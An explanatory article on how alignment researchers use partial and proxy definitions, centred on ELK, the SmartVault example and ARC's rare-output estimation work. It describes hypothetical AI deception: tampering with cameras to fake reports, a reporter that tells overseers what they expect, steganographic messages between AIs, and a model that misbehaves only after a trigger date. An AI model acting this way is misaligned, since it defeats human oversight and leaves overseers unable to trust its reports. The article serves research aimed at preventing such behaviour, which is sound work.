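# Partial and proxy definitions in AI alignment research

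## The missing definition of alignment and the case for partial ones

AI alignment is the field in which researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. "Alignment" also names the property they hope to produce, and a system that lacks it is called "misaligned". Nobody has defined that property precisely enough to prove that any system has it.

Much of the field therefore works on smaller targets. A *partial definition* precisely states one part of alignment, or alignment in a restricted setting, and leaves the rest undefined. A *proxy definition* is a precise property that researchers study in place of the one they care about because it is easier to state or measure. The *intended property* is the informal safety property that motivates either kind of definition. People disagree about how valuable this work is without a full definition of alignment.

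### How training works and where it can go wrong

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers choose a score and use an algorithm that adjusts the weights to improve it, rather than writing the system's behaviour by hand. A score that measures error is called a loss, and the algorithm adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the training examples. If the system takes actions and collects points for the results, the score is called a reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

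The score may not match what people intended. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will produce confidence. *Outer alignment* is the problem of finding a training objective that matches what people intended.

Even with a perfect objective, training may not produce a system that pursues it, because many different networks can score equally well on the same training examples and behave differently elsewhere. The problem of getting a trained system to robustly pursue the objective is called *inner alignment*. For example, Paul Christiano (2018) notes in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* that natural selection optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximize it.

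This kind of problem tends to appear under *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system met in training and those it meets in use. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) recounts an example from 2002. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It scored well, but it would presumably have produced no signal in a room without computers.

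### Two things people mean by "aligned"

Christiano uses a narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a later interview with Daniel Filan he called this *intent alignment*, a useful name because the definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. Suppose the AI goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the AI was trying to get what the operator wanted. Teaching it about the operator's preference would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano keeps the definition narrow on purpose, since a broader one would include many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need different techniques.

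The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that helped to start the field, uses the word far more broadly. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky uses it for the whole research topic of building advanced machine intelligences such that running them leads to good outcomes in the real world. This includes questions like how fast an AI might gain capability. He says that "good" is a placeholder for ideas still under debate. Soares and Fallenstein instead apply the word to systems, and call a system aligned if it is smarter than humans and "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

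The same system can count as aligned under one use of the word and not under the other. For example, a laboratory might ask an AI assistant to train its successor. The assistant sincerely tries to build what the laboratory wants but misjudges the training data, and the successor deceives its operators and does great damage. On Christiano's definition, the assistant was aligned throughout, because he lists building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one among the mistakes an aligned assistant can make. If the test is whether running the system led to good outcomes, the assistant failed badly.

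The narrow definition looks easier to work on because it separates having the right aim from knowing everything about the world. But Christiano himself calls it "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network, and he thinks "what H wants" is an even worse problem. In 2018 he expected the definition to correspond to some more precise concept, but thought it might take significant progress to find out whether it did.

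Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three other uses of "alignment": reliable performance of tasks, avoidance of harmful social trends, and avoidance of an AI takeover. They argue that progress on one can set back another. For example, reducing a language model's tendency to make things up should limit misinformation, but someone who fears takeover may object because it also makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Whether an experiment "improved alignment" can therefore depend on what the speaker means by the word. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that a claim of alignment must specify for whom, to what degree, and by what standard.

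### The objection

A security proof in cryptography starts by defining the attacker and what counts as a break. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) tries to apply cryptography's methods to AI agents. Alignment has no equivalent definitions, because researchers have not agreed on what an AI system might be able to do or what event would show that it has become misaligned. A sceptic can therefore fairly ask what a theorem about alignment would prove, and whether an encouraging experiment measured the right thing.

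Soares and Fallenstein argue that when mistakes could be catastrophic, extensive testing and a gut feeling that the system will keep working are not enough. People need to understand precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and why it should solve it. They use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by backtracking through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, so his description wasn't a practical program, but it supplied the concepts people needed to justify confidence in practical programs. Alignment lacks even a definition of success, which chess has in the rule for checkmate.

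Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and doubts that the gap can be closed. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of that year, its action was fine. If Transformers later contributed to some disaster, anyone who judges by consequences could declare the system misaligned after the fact, and misalignment would become a label for whatever went badly. The alternative is to fix a target in advance, but people disagree about the target, it changes over time, and AI systems may change it. Großmann also collects results showing that even with a fixed target, it is hard to check whether a system meets it. Verifying simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method does it efficiently in every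 case. And a finite number of observations is not enough, in general, to guarantee behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

These arguments differ in scope. The Transformer example is a problem for a definition based on outcomes, but much less so for intent alignment, which is difficult for a different reason, that nobody can observe intentions directly. The hardness results concern general procedures that must work in every case. Großmann accepts that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achievable under restricted conditions. That leaves room for partial definitions, but not for a certificate of alignment.

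### The reply

The reply is that research can start with much less than a definition, as long as it is precise enough to tell that a proposal fails. Christiano (2021) makes this case most fully in *My research methodology*. He picks out one blatant kind of failure, an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, and calls such a system "egregiously misaligned". He then alternates between thinking of a training method that might avoid this failure and thinking of a plausible story in which the method leads to it anyway. Such a story is a *counterexample*, a described situation in which a proposed method clearly produces the bad behaviour that its designers meant it to prevent. He also rejects a method if it makes the AI uncompetitive with systems that lack the safeguard.

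Christiano's first example is a simple scheme based on human feedback. The AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any given action. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted videos would get high ratings. Suppose the model that predicts the videos comes to represent the world better than the raters understand it. Under some plans, the AI will gain influence in ways the raters can't recognize and use it to tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look better than any real future, so the search selects the plan that produces the fake. Christiano doesn't claim to know whether or when this would happen, but nothing in the story contradicts what he knows about the world, and that is enough for him to drop the scheme and look for another.

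That verdict did not require a definition of alignment. Let B(M, s) mean that method M leads to unacceptable behaviour in situation s. Certifying M means showing that B(M, s) is false for every s, which requires knowing what counts as unacceptable in every situation, but a single s where B(M, s) is clearly true is enough to reject M. Suppose researchers agree on a set of blatant cases that would count as unacceptable under any eventual definition. A failure in one of these cases then counts against M permanently. If M avoids them all, it could still behave unacceptably in less blatant ways, and the objection still applies to those.

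A story about how a method fails can itself fail. To challenge a later proposal, which searches for models of the world that a human can understand, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts events by simulating physics at the level of atoms. This story failed because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. He then revised the story to use a model that was simpler than full physics but still alien to humans, and the difficulty for the proposal returned. This way of working has a precedent in early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security.

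The main weakness is the word "plausible". In a comment under the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to abandon a method. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something proves it implausible. The rule is usable, but two careful people could apply it and disagree, which is less likely with a counterexample in mathematics. Christiano grants that the problem statement is very imprecise, and he doesn't expect to end up with a proof of safety. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. He thought a failed search would probably turn up simple hard cases that show where the difficulty lies.

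### Worst case and average case

Christiano uses a *worst-case standard*, meaning he rejects a method if it fails in any plausible situation, however unlikely. An *average-case standard* allows some failures and measures how often they occur, or how severe they are, over a stated range of inputs.

The worst-case standard suits theoretical work because thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and extreme toy situations become fair tests. Scale is another reason to use the standard, since, as Großmann points out, very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. At one failure per ten million uses, a system with a billion daily uses would fail a hundred times a day. However, there may be no method that meets the standard, and it can rule out methods that would have worked well in the real world.

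Averages are easier to measure, but an average is always over a particular distribution of inputs, and under distribution shift the system meets a different one. Researchers also don't fall into fixed camps on this choice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked when he spoke to Filan, states a target in average-case form in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The target is for a method of estimating a network's behaviour to do at least as well as random sampling, on average over networks of a given design.

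### What a partial definition restricts

A partial definition becomes precise by giving something up. Researchers have restricted at least six things:

- The questions asked. They require only that a model report facts it already uses in its predictions, such as whether the diamond that the cameras show is really still in its vault.
- The setting. They assume that no small number of decisions matters much, so that engineers can train errors away before the errors add up.
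- The property. They replace alignment with a single trait, for example truthfulness, or *corrigibility*, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown and not to undermine them.
- The model of the world. They draw an agent's decisions and the variables those decisions affect as a graph, then derive from the graph what the agent has an incentive to influence.
- The judge. They take the approval of some *overseer* as the standard for good behaviour, the overseer being a person, a group or a process.
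- The test environment. They plant a hidden fact or behaviour in a model and score a method on whether it finds it.

Some targets restrict two of these at once. Jha and colleagues recommend giving any narrower target its own name. Their example is "preference alignment", which requires that a system have something like preferences and that those preferences be desirable by some standard. With a separate name, a critic can dispute that the model has preferences at all, or accept the result but dispute that it bears on takeover.

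Four questions help to judge any such target: what it specifies, what it leaves out, what research followed from it, and whether meeting it would produce the intended property. Authors often say too little about what their target leaves out. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recommends that AI developers describe the limits of their guarantees in enough detail that anyone who thinks of a new threat can check whether it is in scope.

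The reward in human-feedback training is a convenient test case for partial definitions. It scores each answer by how strongly a trained network predicts that raters will prefer it, and it leaves out whatever raters can't see or don't notice. Later research produced the usual method for training chatbots, as well as experiments on the proxy's limits. Gao and colleagues, whose work Großmann cites, found that optimizing harder against a learned reward first improved performance on a more trusted "gold" measure and then made it worse. Meeting the target therefore does not ensure the result people wanted. The researchers could locate the turning point only because both the proxy and the gold measure were numerical and could be compared.

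## Eliciting latent knowledge in the worst case

To predict the world well, a network may need to represent some of the facts that human raters can't see. Facts that a model uses in its predictions but does not report are its *latent knowledge*. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report them, a problem usually called ELK. The report was ARC's first, and it applies Christiano's method of proposals and failure stories to this one problem over more than a hundred pages.

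### The SmartVault

The running example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, devices that act on the room. The owner can watch through the camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI operates them.

The central part of this AI is a network called the *predictor*, which predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. The AI chooses its actions using the camera scheme from *My research methodology*, and the scheme has the same weakness here. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake can produce the same video as one that keeps the real diamond safe.

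More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues favour adding them but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera. They also dislike the idea of people installing more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes asking the predictor itself. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, its computation must represent the tampering somewhere. The paper therefore adds a second output, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked. The main difficulty is training the reporter to answer honestly.

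### What would count as a solution

The general problem starts from an *unaligned benchmark*, which is whatever model engineers would have built if they had ignored the problem. It consists of an architecture M with adjustable weights θ, a loss L, and an algorithm that finds weights θ\* with a low loss. The SmartVault's predictor is one example. A solution has to supply a modified architecture M⁺, which has the same inputs and outputs as M but can also answer a question Q in ordinary language. It also has to supply a training procedure that uses about as much computation as the original. The resulting model must meet three conditions:

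1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about as low as the benchmark's.
3. When somebody asks Q, it does not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer A′.

Running time and loss are easy to measure, and the conditions on them make concrete Christiano's requirement that a safeguard not make an AI uncompetitive. Without these conditions, a researcher could "solve" the problem by replacing the predictor with a weaker model that people fully understand, and someone else would deploy the stronger one.

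The condition on answers is the one that matters for safety, and it depends on a word in quotation marks. It does not require answers to be true. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the owner, the reporter can say that the diamond is safe and still meet the condition.

### First round: training on easy questions

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a *builder*, who proposes training strategies, and a *breaker*, who tries to defeat them. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail. The builder says what kind of reporter the strategy should produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible. If this argument succeeds, the breaker needs another story. Otherwise, the builder has to propose a new strategy.

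The builder first tries what most engineers would, training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. In these cases a weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens, and any tampering is clumsy enough to see. The builder hopes that the reporter will keep answering honestly in cases that people can't follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already has to infer what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer questions about it.

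To reply, the breaker needs a predictor simple enough to reason about. It supposes that the predictor does inference in a *Bayes net*, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Given the video so far and a sequence of actions, the predictor works out probabilities for all the other nodes, including the rest of the video. The breaker supposes that people also reason with a Bayes net, but one with different nodes.

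The builder wants a reporter called the *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's nodes into human ones. For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks which human description fits them.

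The breaker's bad reporter is the *human simulator*. It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

Let t(s) be the direct translator's answer in situation s, and h(s) the human simulator's. The training set contains only situations in which people can tell what happened, so t(s) = h(s) = the human label for every s in it. Both reporters therefore have zero training error, and the loss favors neither. Their answers differ only when a person watching the video would be wrong. If a thief has faked the feed, t(s) is "no" and h(s) is "yes", and a reporter that says "yes" restores the original incentive to fake the feed.

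Labeling errors make it even harder to train a direct translator instead of a human simulator. If people mislabel one example in a thousand, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and keeps its perfect score, while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly sets this problem aside, on the expectation that a method which reliably found the direct translator with perfect labels would also tolerate a few errors.

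They don't claim that training would produce the human simulator, only that nothing in the strategy rules it out. They also don't think real networks are Bayes nets, but a predictor could work this way, at least for some parts of the world, and they want a strategy that works however the predictor reasons. They find it hard to see why a reporter that was honest with a messy, realistic predictor should fail with such a tidy one.

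### Second round: labels from a human operator

The human simulator did well because every label came from someone watching the video. The builder next proposes getting labels from a person who knows more than the viewers. A trusted operator controls the vault by hand, tries to fool the viewers, and then labels what really happened.

Suppose there are a hundred flaws in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who watches the result thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the question wrong in training. The direct translator gets it right, as long as the predictor has noticed what the operator did. So the builder has defeated the original counterexample.

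The breaker responds with a better simulator, a reporter that makes the best inferences it can in the human Bayes net instead of copying a particular observer. The operator's plan still uses only ideas that a person can have, and an observer who heard it explained would understand it, so this reporter would check for all hundred flaws and find number 9. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, so the breaker requires only that the reporter be about as good at spotting the operator's tricks as the predictor is. The reporter then errs in training only when the predictor has also missed the trick, and the direct translator errs in those cases too, so once again no training example favours honesty.

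Once deployed, the vault's AI may find attacks that depend on something missing from the human Bayes net. In one hypothetical example, a fact about transistors lets an attacker corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous to people. The reporter goes through every human idea and finds no sign of the attack, so it says that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor used the transistor fact to predict the video.

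The builder next proposes teaching people about transistors, with AI assistants to speed up the science. The breaker answers that ordinary training may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. In that case, the problem statement's limit on computation stops the assistants from catching up. If people instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, that model may have no node for "diamond", and they could then use it to label only the video itself. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls the task of matching up two such models "ontology identification", an ontology being the set of things a model uses to describe the world.

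### A case with an exact right answer

Better labels never separated the human simulator from the direct translator, so the builder turns to penalizing properties of the reporter's internal workings, such as complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The breaker replies that the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets bigger, while the human model stays the same size, so past some point the dictionary is more complex and the penalty favors the human simulator.

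This has been worked out exactly for a toy universe based on Conway's Game of Life. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor reasons about cells and assigns a probability p(τ) to each possible history τ of the grid. The people in this universe see only total counts over large blocks, not individual cells, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally.

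Every human object corresponds to a definite pattern of cells, so an honest answer has an exact definition. The probability that object o is at location l at time T is

P(o, l, T) = Σ p(τ), summed over all histories τ in which o's pattern of cells appears at l at time T.

The human simulator instead converts each history into block counts, works out what a person would infer from them, and averages the results. The direct translator has to store the full pattern of every object to compute P, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in them, whereas the human simulator has to store the rules by which objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a penalty on complexity selects the human simulator, and a similar argument applies to a penalty on computing time.

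In a real vault, people could dispute the honest translation of an alien concept. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't specify the right translation in general, or even say why one should exist. In the Game of Life case, the formula contains the translation, so a proposal that fails there fails by a precise standard, though the result applies only to that universe.

They thought some penalties were less hopeless than others. They could not rule out that a clever set of hard questions would make honesty the policy that takes the least computing time, and they left this possibility for further research.

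### Whether the hard cases would ever arise

The most natural objection is that the worst case may never occur. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest in early 2022, acknowledges that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". It lists nine features that make the problem hard, and a new proposal had to work in a world that had all of them at once. For example, the predictor's Bayes net is vastly larger than the human one yet has a shorter description, and tampering can be impossible to discover afterwards. The original report also concedes that one of its illustrations, in which more and more layers of physics separate the predictor's concepts from human ones, isn't very realistic and couldn't go on forever in a finite world. Real networks trained on easy questions may turn out to answer hard ones honestly.

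Christiano and colleagues think that might well happen, but they don't want to depend on it. A method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also argue that worst-case work is useful even if it never finds a solution, because experimenters who know how a strategy could fail know what to look for. In an emergency, they suggest drawing on the failed proposals to train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as dangerous if any one of them reports tampering.

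These are good reasons to do the research, but they aren't evidence that the hard cases are likely. We also can't tell from the counterexamples how often the easy-questions strategy would fail with real networks. Finding out requires experiments, and researchers have since built datasets modelled on the SmartVault to run them.

### Recognizing knowledge without defining it

The problem statement forbids answers that the model "knows" are worse, and the authors say plainly that they have no formal definition of knowledge. What they offer is a list of features which, when they all occur together, make it very hard to deny that the model knew better. Suppose the model gave answer A ("the diamond is in the room") when A′ ("it is gone") was correct. The case against it is compelling if:

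- The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, Z, here the whereabouts of the diamond.
- A and A′ are very different answers.
- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The AI understands how people use the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly where people could work out Z for themselves.
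- Z matters for the original task, in the sense that the best output would have been different if Z had been different.
- Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks Z, and this helps to explain why its loss is low.
- On this particular input, that feature gives the AI a much lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would have had if A were right.

The items about loss keep the standard from being too easy to meet. A quantity in the network that happened to correlate with theft but played no part in its predictions would not count. The SmartVault's predictor meets the standard because it predicted the video correctly by modeling what the thief would do.

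A single plausible situation with all the listed features is enough to refute a proposal, because the authors treat it as compelling evidence that the model knew better. The absence of such situations wouldn't prove that a proposal works, because the authors don't claim that the features are necessary for knowledge. For example, a model might know something that affects the world only in ways nobody understands, and this knowledge would fail the test about observable effects.

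The criteria would also be hard to apply in practice. The breaker invents the predictor and so can stipulate which part of the predictor's computation tracks the diamond. With a real network, somebody would have to find that part, and the paper says it has no way to test its criteria in an arbitrary situation.

Even when the list is used to refute a proposal, it doesn't prove that the model knew something. The authors can imagine a case that has every listed feature but in which the model intuitively didn't know, and the builder would be free to argue that it didn't. They don't expect a formal definition of the problem until somebody has solved it, and until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

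Readers objected to this in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work. Charlie Steiner doubted that being "the same diamond" is a fact about the diamond itself. He argued that it depends on how people divide the world into concepts, and that an AI under pressure to find plans that pass the test may find cases where the human concept no longer clearly applies. Ramana Kumar questioned whether it could be unambiguous that a diamond is present if no set of observations would let a person tell. He argued that if "any set of observations" really means any, the two kinds of ambiguity are the same.

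ARC replied that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" either, but that clear examples are easy to construct. In a simple toy universe, one can see exactly what makes people believe there is a diamond, and see that the diamond is missing, even though nothing those people could do would reveal this. ARC added that the definitions work better for judging a given counterexample than as formal statements. It also conceded that precise definitions might be very useful for solving the problem, even if nobody needs them to reject the current proposals.

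This seems a fair answer to Kumar, and it covers every proposal that fails in a clear case. It is a weaker answer to Steiner, who worries about what happens later. If a strategy survived all the clear cases, its remaining failures would be among the unclear ones, where the authors have the least to guide them. They think getting that far would already be significant progress.

### Narrow questions

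Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict the problem to clear cases, and call this version *narrow* elicitation. It covers questions that already mean something to people and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was happening. The method of a theft can be arbitrarily exotic, provided that the outcome is ordinary, such as a missing diamond.

This leaves out border cases. If somebody replaces the atoms of the diamond one by one over many years, it is unclear whether that counts as robbery, and the reporter may give either answer. It also leaves out explaining new concepts. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7, because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. The AI may call this chance, since people have no other explanation for it. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes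 him say "Paris", the AI must not say that he answered from what he learned at school, which is how people would explain the answer but is false in this case.

The most worrying omission is subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing along the way looks wrong to them, so narrow elicitation gives no warning. The authors separately suggest comparing what the person would have wanted after watching other, equally acceptable advertisements. If only one advertisement leads to paperclips, that suggests manipulation. The authors call this approach a best guess that needs much more work.

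Even so, they think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to deploy powerful AI safely. People who know that they are alive, healthy and not deceived about their surroundings can leave the harder questions to their future selves, and the report sketches a scheme for delegating decisions to them. But the scheme would need a trained system that pursues the resulting goal. They say their plan would not remove the danger even if people carried it out perfectly, because a system could behave well in training and seek power once in use. They expect the techniques behind an ELK solution to help with that problem too. By their account, then, meeting the ELK condition would provide a large part of safety, but not all of it, by giving people honest answers to plain questions.

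### What came of it

In the report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. His co-authors had different views.

The contest drew 197 proposals in January and February 2022. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), records 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win if it survived all the counterexamples published so far, even if a new one defeated it. The judges gave a counterexample for each main family of proposals. ARC had also offered $50,000 for an idea that was new to it and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat, but no proposal won that prize. ARC was surprised by how many entrants converged on approaches it had already considered.

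One popular family of proposals rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that the truth is more useful than a simulated human opinion. The breaker replied that the reporter could pass coded messages to the second AI in the phrasing of its answers. Entrants found ways to restrict these messages. The breaker then had to suppose that the reporter hides its code in answers that nobody can check, such as answers about events on the dark side of the moon. The judges decided that this was a substantial extra assumption about the world, and awarded prizes to the proposals that had forced the breaker to make it.

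ARC acknowledges that the judging involved "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The difficult calls it describes were about whether a counterexample was new or how much extra pessimism it required, not whether a model really knew something. So the missing definition of knowledge caused less trouble than one might have expected, and the looser notion of a plausible situation caused more.

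By the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had changed direction. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond and the cameras, but proposes finding the usual reason why a diamond shows up on camera and raising an alarm when a prediction came about for some other reason. Whether this counts as the major progress to which Christiano gave a 25 percent chance depends on how promising one finds the plan. It was not a solution, and a later reviewer of the original announcement wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, ELK was still open. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the approaches in the 2021 report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing", though ARC still refers readers of its website to that report for its methodology.

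The new plan also had a definitional problem, because it relied on explaining a model's behaviour. A former ARC theorist who became sceptical of the programme, for reasons given in the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that it was always "a little fuzzy" what a sufficient explanation would be. ARC dealt with this by asking what an explanation should let people do, and chose two tasks as tests: detecting anomalies like a faked diamond, and estimating the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a random sample.

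## Estimating rare failures better than sampling can

Estimating the probability of very rare outputs turned out to be much easier to state precisely than detecting anomalies, ARC's other test for an explanation. ARC calls the first task *low probability estimation*. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) defines it as estimating the probability that a language model M outputs a target token t (a word or piece of a word) on an input drawn from a distribution D. In a safety application, the target would be a catastrophic action.

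Rare failures matter because distribution shift can make them common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet, and behaves well only until it is. An ordinary tester would have to write a convincing input from 2032, such as a newspaper, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in the forgery. A tester with a good estimator of small probabilities could instead fill in the president's name and other details at random, so that a tiny fraction of the forgeries would be convincing. The estimated failure rate would then be above zero even if nobody had found an input that triggers the failure.

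ARC's first experiments used transformers with one to four layers and target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The method inspired by ARC's ideas split the model's final internal state into two parts, treated them as independent, and recombined parts from different inputs. It beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the event more common and then corrects for the alteration. Hilton still expects methods that use a model's internals to perform best in the hardest cases, where inputs that trigger the failure are nearly impossible to find.

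### ARC's 2025 goal

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganized its research around a more specific goal, which *Competing with sampling* explains with a simple training scheme. Engineers build a detector C that marks each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). The detector could be a group of language models that investigate each output at length. One optimizer searches for an input distribution D on which C often flags M's outputs, and another adjusts M to reduce the flags. Both require the probability of a flagged output, which is the average E[C(M(x))] over inputs x from D. Sampling is far too slow if flags are rare. ARC wants to estimate this probability more accurately than sampling can with the same amount of computation.

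Suppose C flags an output exactly when three conditions all hold. On inputs from D, the conditions are independent and each holds one time in a million. The probability of a flag is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. Someone who knew this structure could instead estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, using about a million samples for each, or about 3 million in total.

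This method needs fewer samples only because it assumes the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the product of their probabilities would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

ARC doesn't expect people to find this kind of structure by reading a network, or even to understand it once an algorithm has found it. The explanation could be a formal object as large and unreadable as the network, as long as another algorithm can use it to produce an estimate.

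### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its general conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. Let M be an architecture and θ its weights, so that M_θ takes a string of bits x and returns a number. Here M_θ can be the model and the detector combined. In ARC's first attempt, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times the length of θ. For every tolerance ε > 0, three things must hold:

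1. G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. Its squared error, (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])², is at most ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network.

The two bounds describe what sampling achieves. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs takes 1/ε² times as long as running it once, and the expected squared error of the average output is the variance divided by the number of samples. For ε = 0.01, the estimator has to do about as well as averaging 10,000 samples.

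This version is trivial as it stands. The explanation π can be anything of the right length, so it can contain the value of E[M_θ(x)], which G then copies out. Both bounds hold even though π explains nothing.

The Alignment Research Center repaired the statement by adding a second input c, the *context*, which varies at random while π stays fixed. The error bound became

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

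Each context now has its own right answer. There are about 10³⁰ possible contexts of only 100 bits, far too many for π to list their answers, so π has to contain something that helps with questions nobody has chosen in advance. The bound applies on average over contexts because a context could itself encode a program, and no fixed explanation could cover the worst possible program.

The principle requires only that G match sampling, because some facts about a network have no deeper explanation. For example, a circuit's output might depend on only 10 of its input bits and, by chance, be 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can identify those bits, but G still has to go through the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it will do slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks,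 which have a lot of structure.

### What "mechanistic" means

The third condition has no formal definition, but without it, sampling would satisfy the principle, at least on average over its random draws. ARC wants the condition to rule out the assumption that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen.

Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0. The estimator tries a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the network returns 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred outputs it has seen but keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs until it has an argument that they are similar. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation for this, and the estimator may give 1 once it has that explanation.

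The Alignment Research Center concedes that the principle isn't fully formal but says it is "formal enough to guide our research". Hilton reports that ARC's researchers can classify most methods with confidence, but not in a way outsiders can check. The word "knows" in the ELK problem is in a similar position. One practical difference is that the other two conditions are numerical. An estimator fails if its error is larger than sampling's for the same computation, and nobody has to judge whether the failure story was plausible. But the failure of one estimator doesn't refute the principle, which is only that a good one exists.

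### The result for random networks

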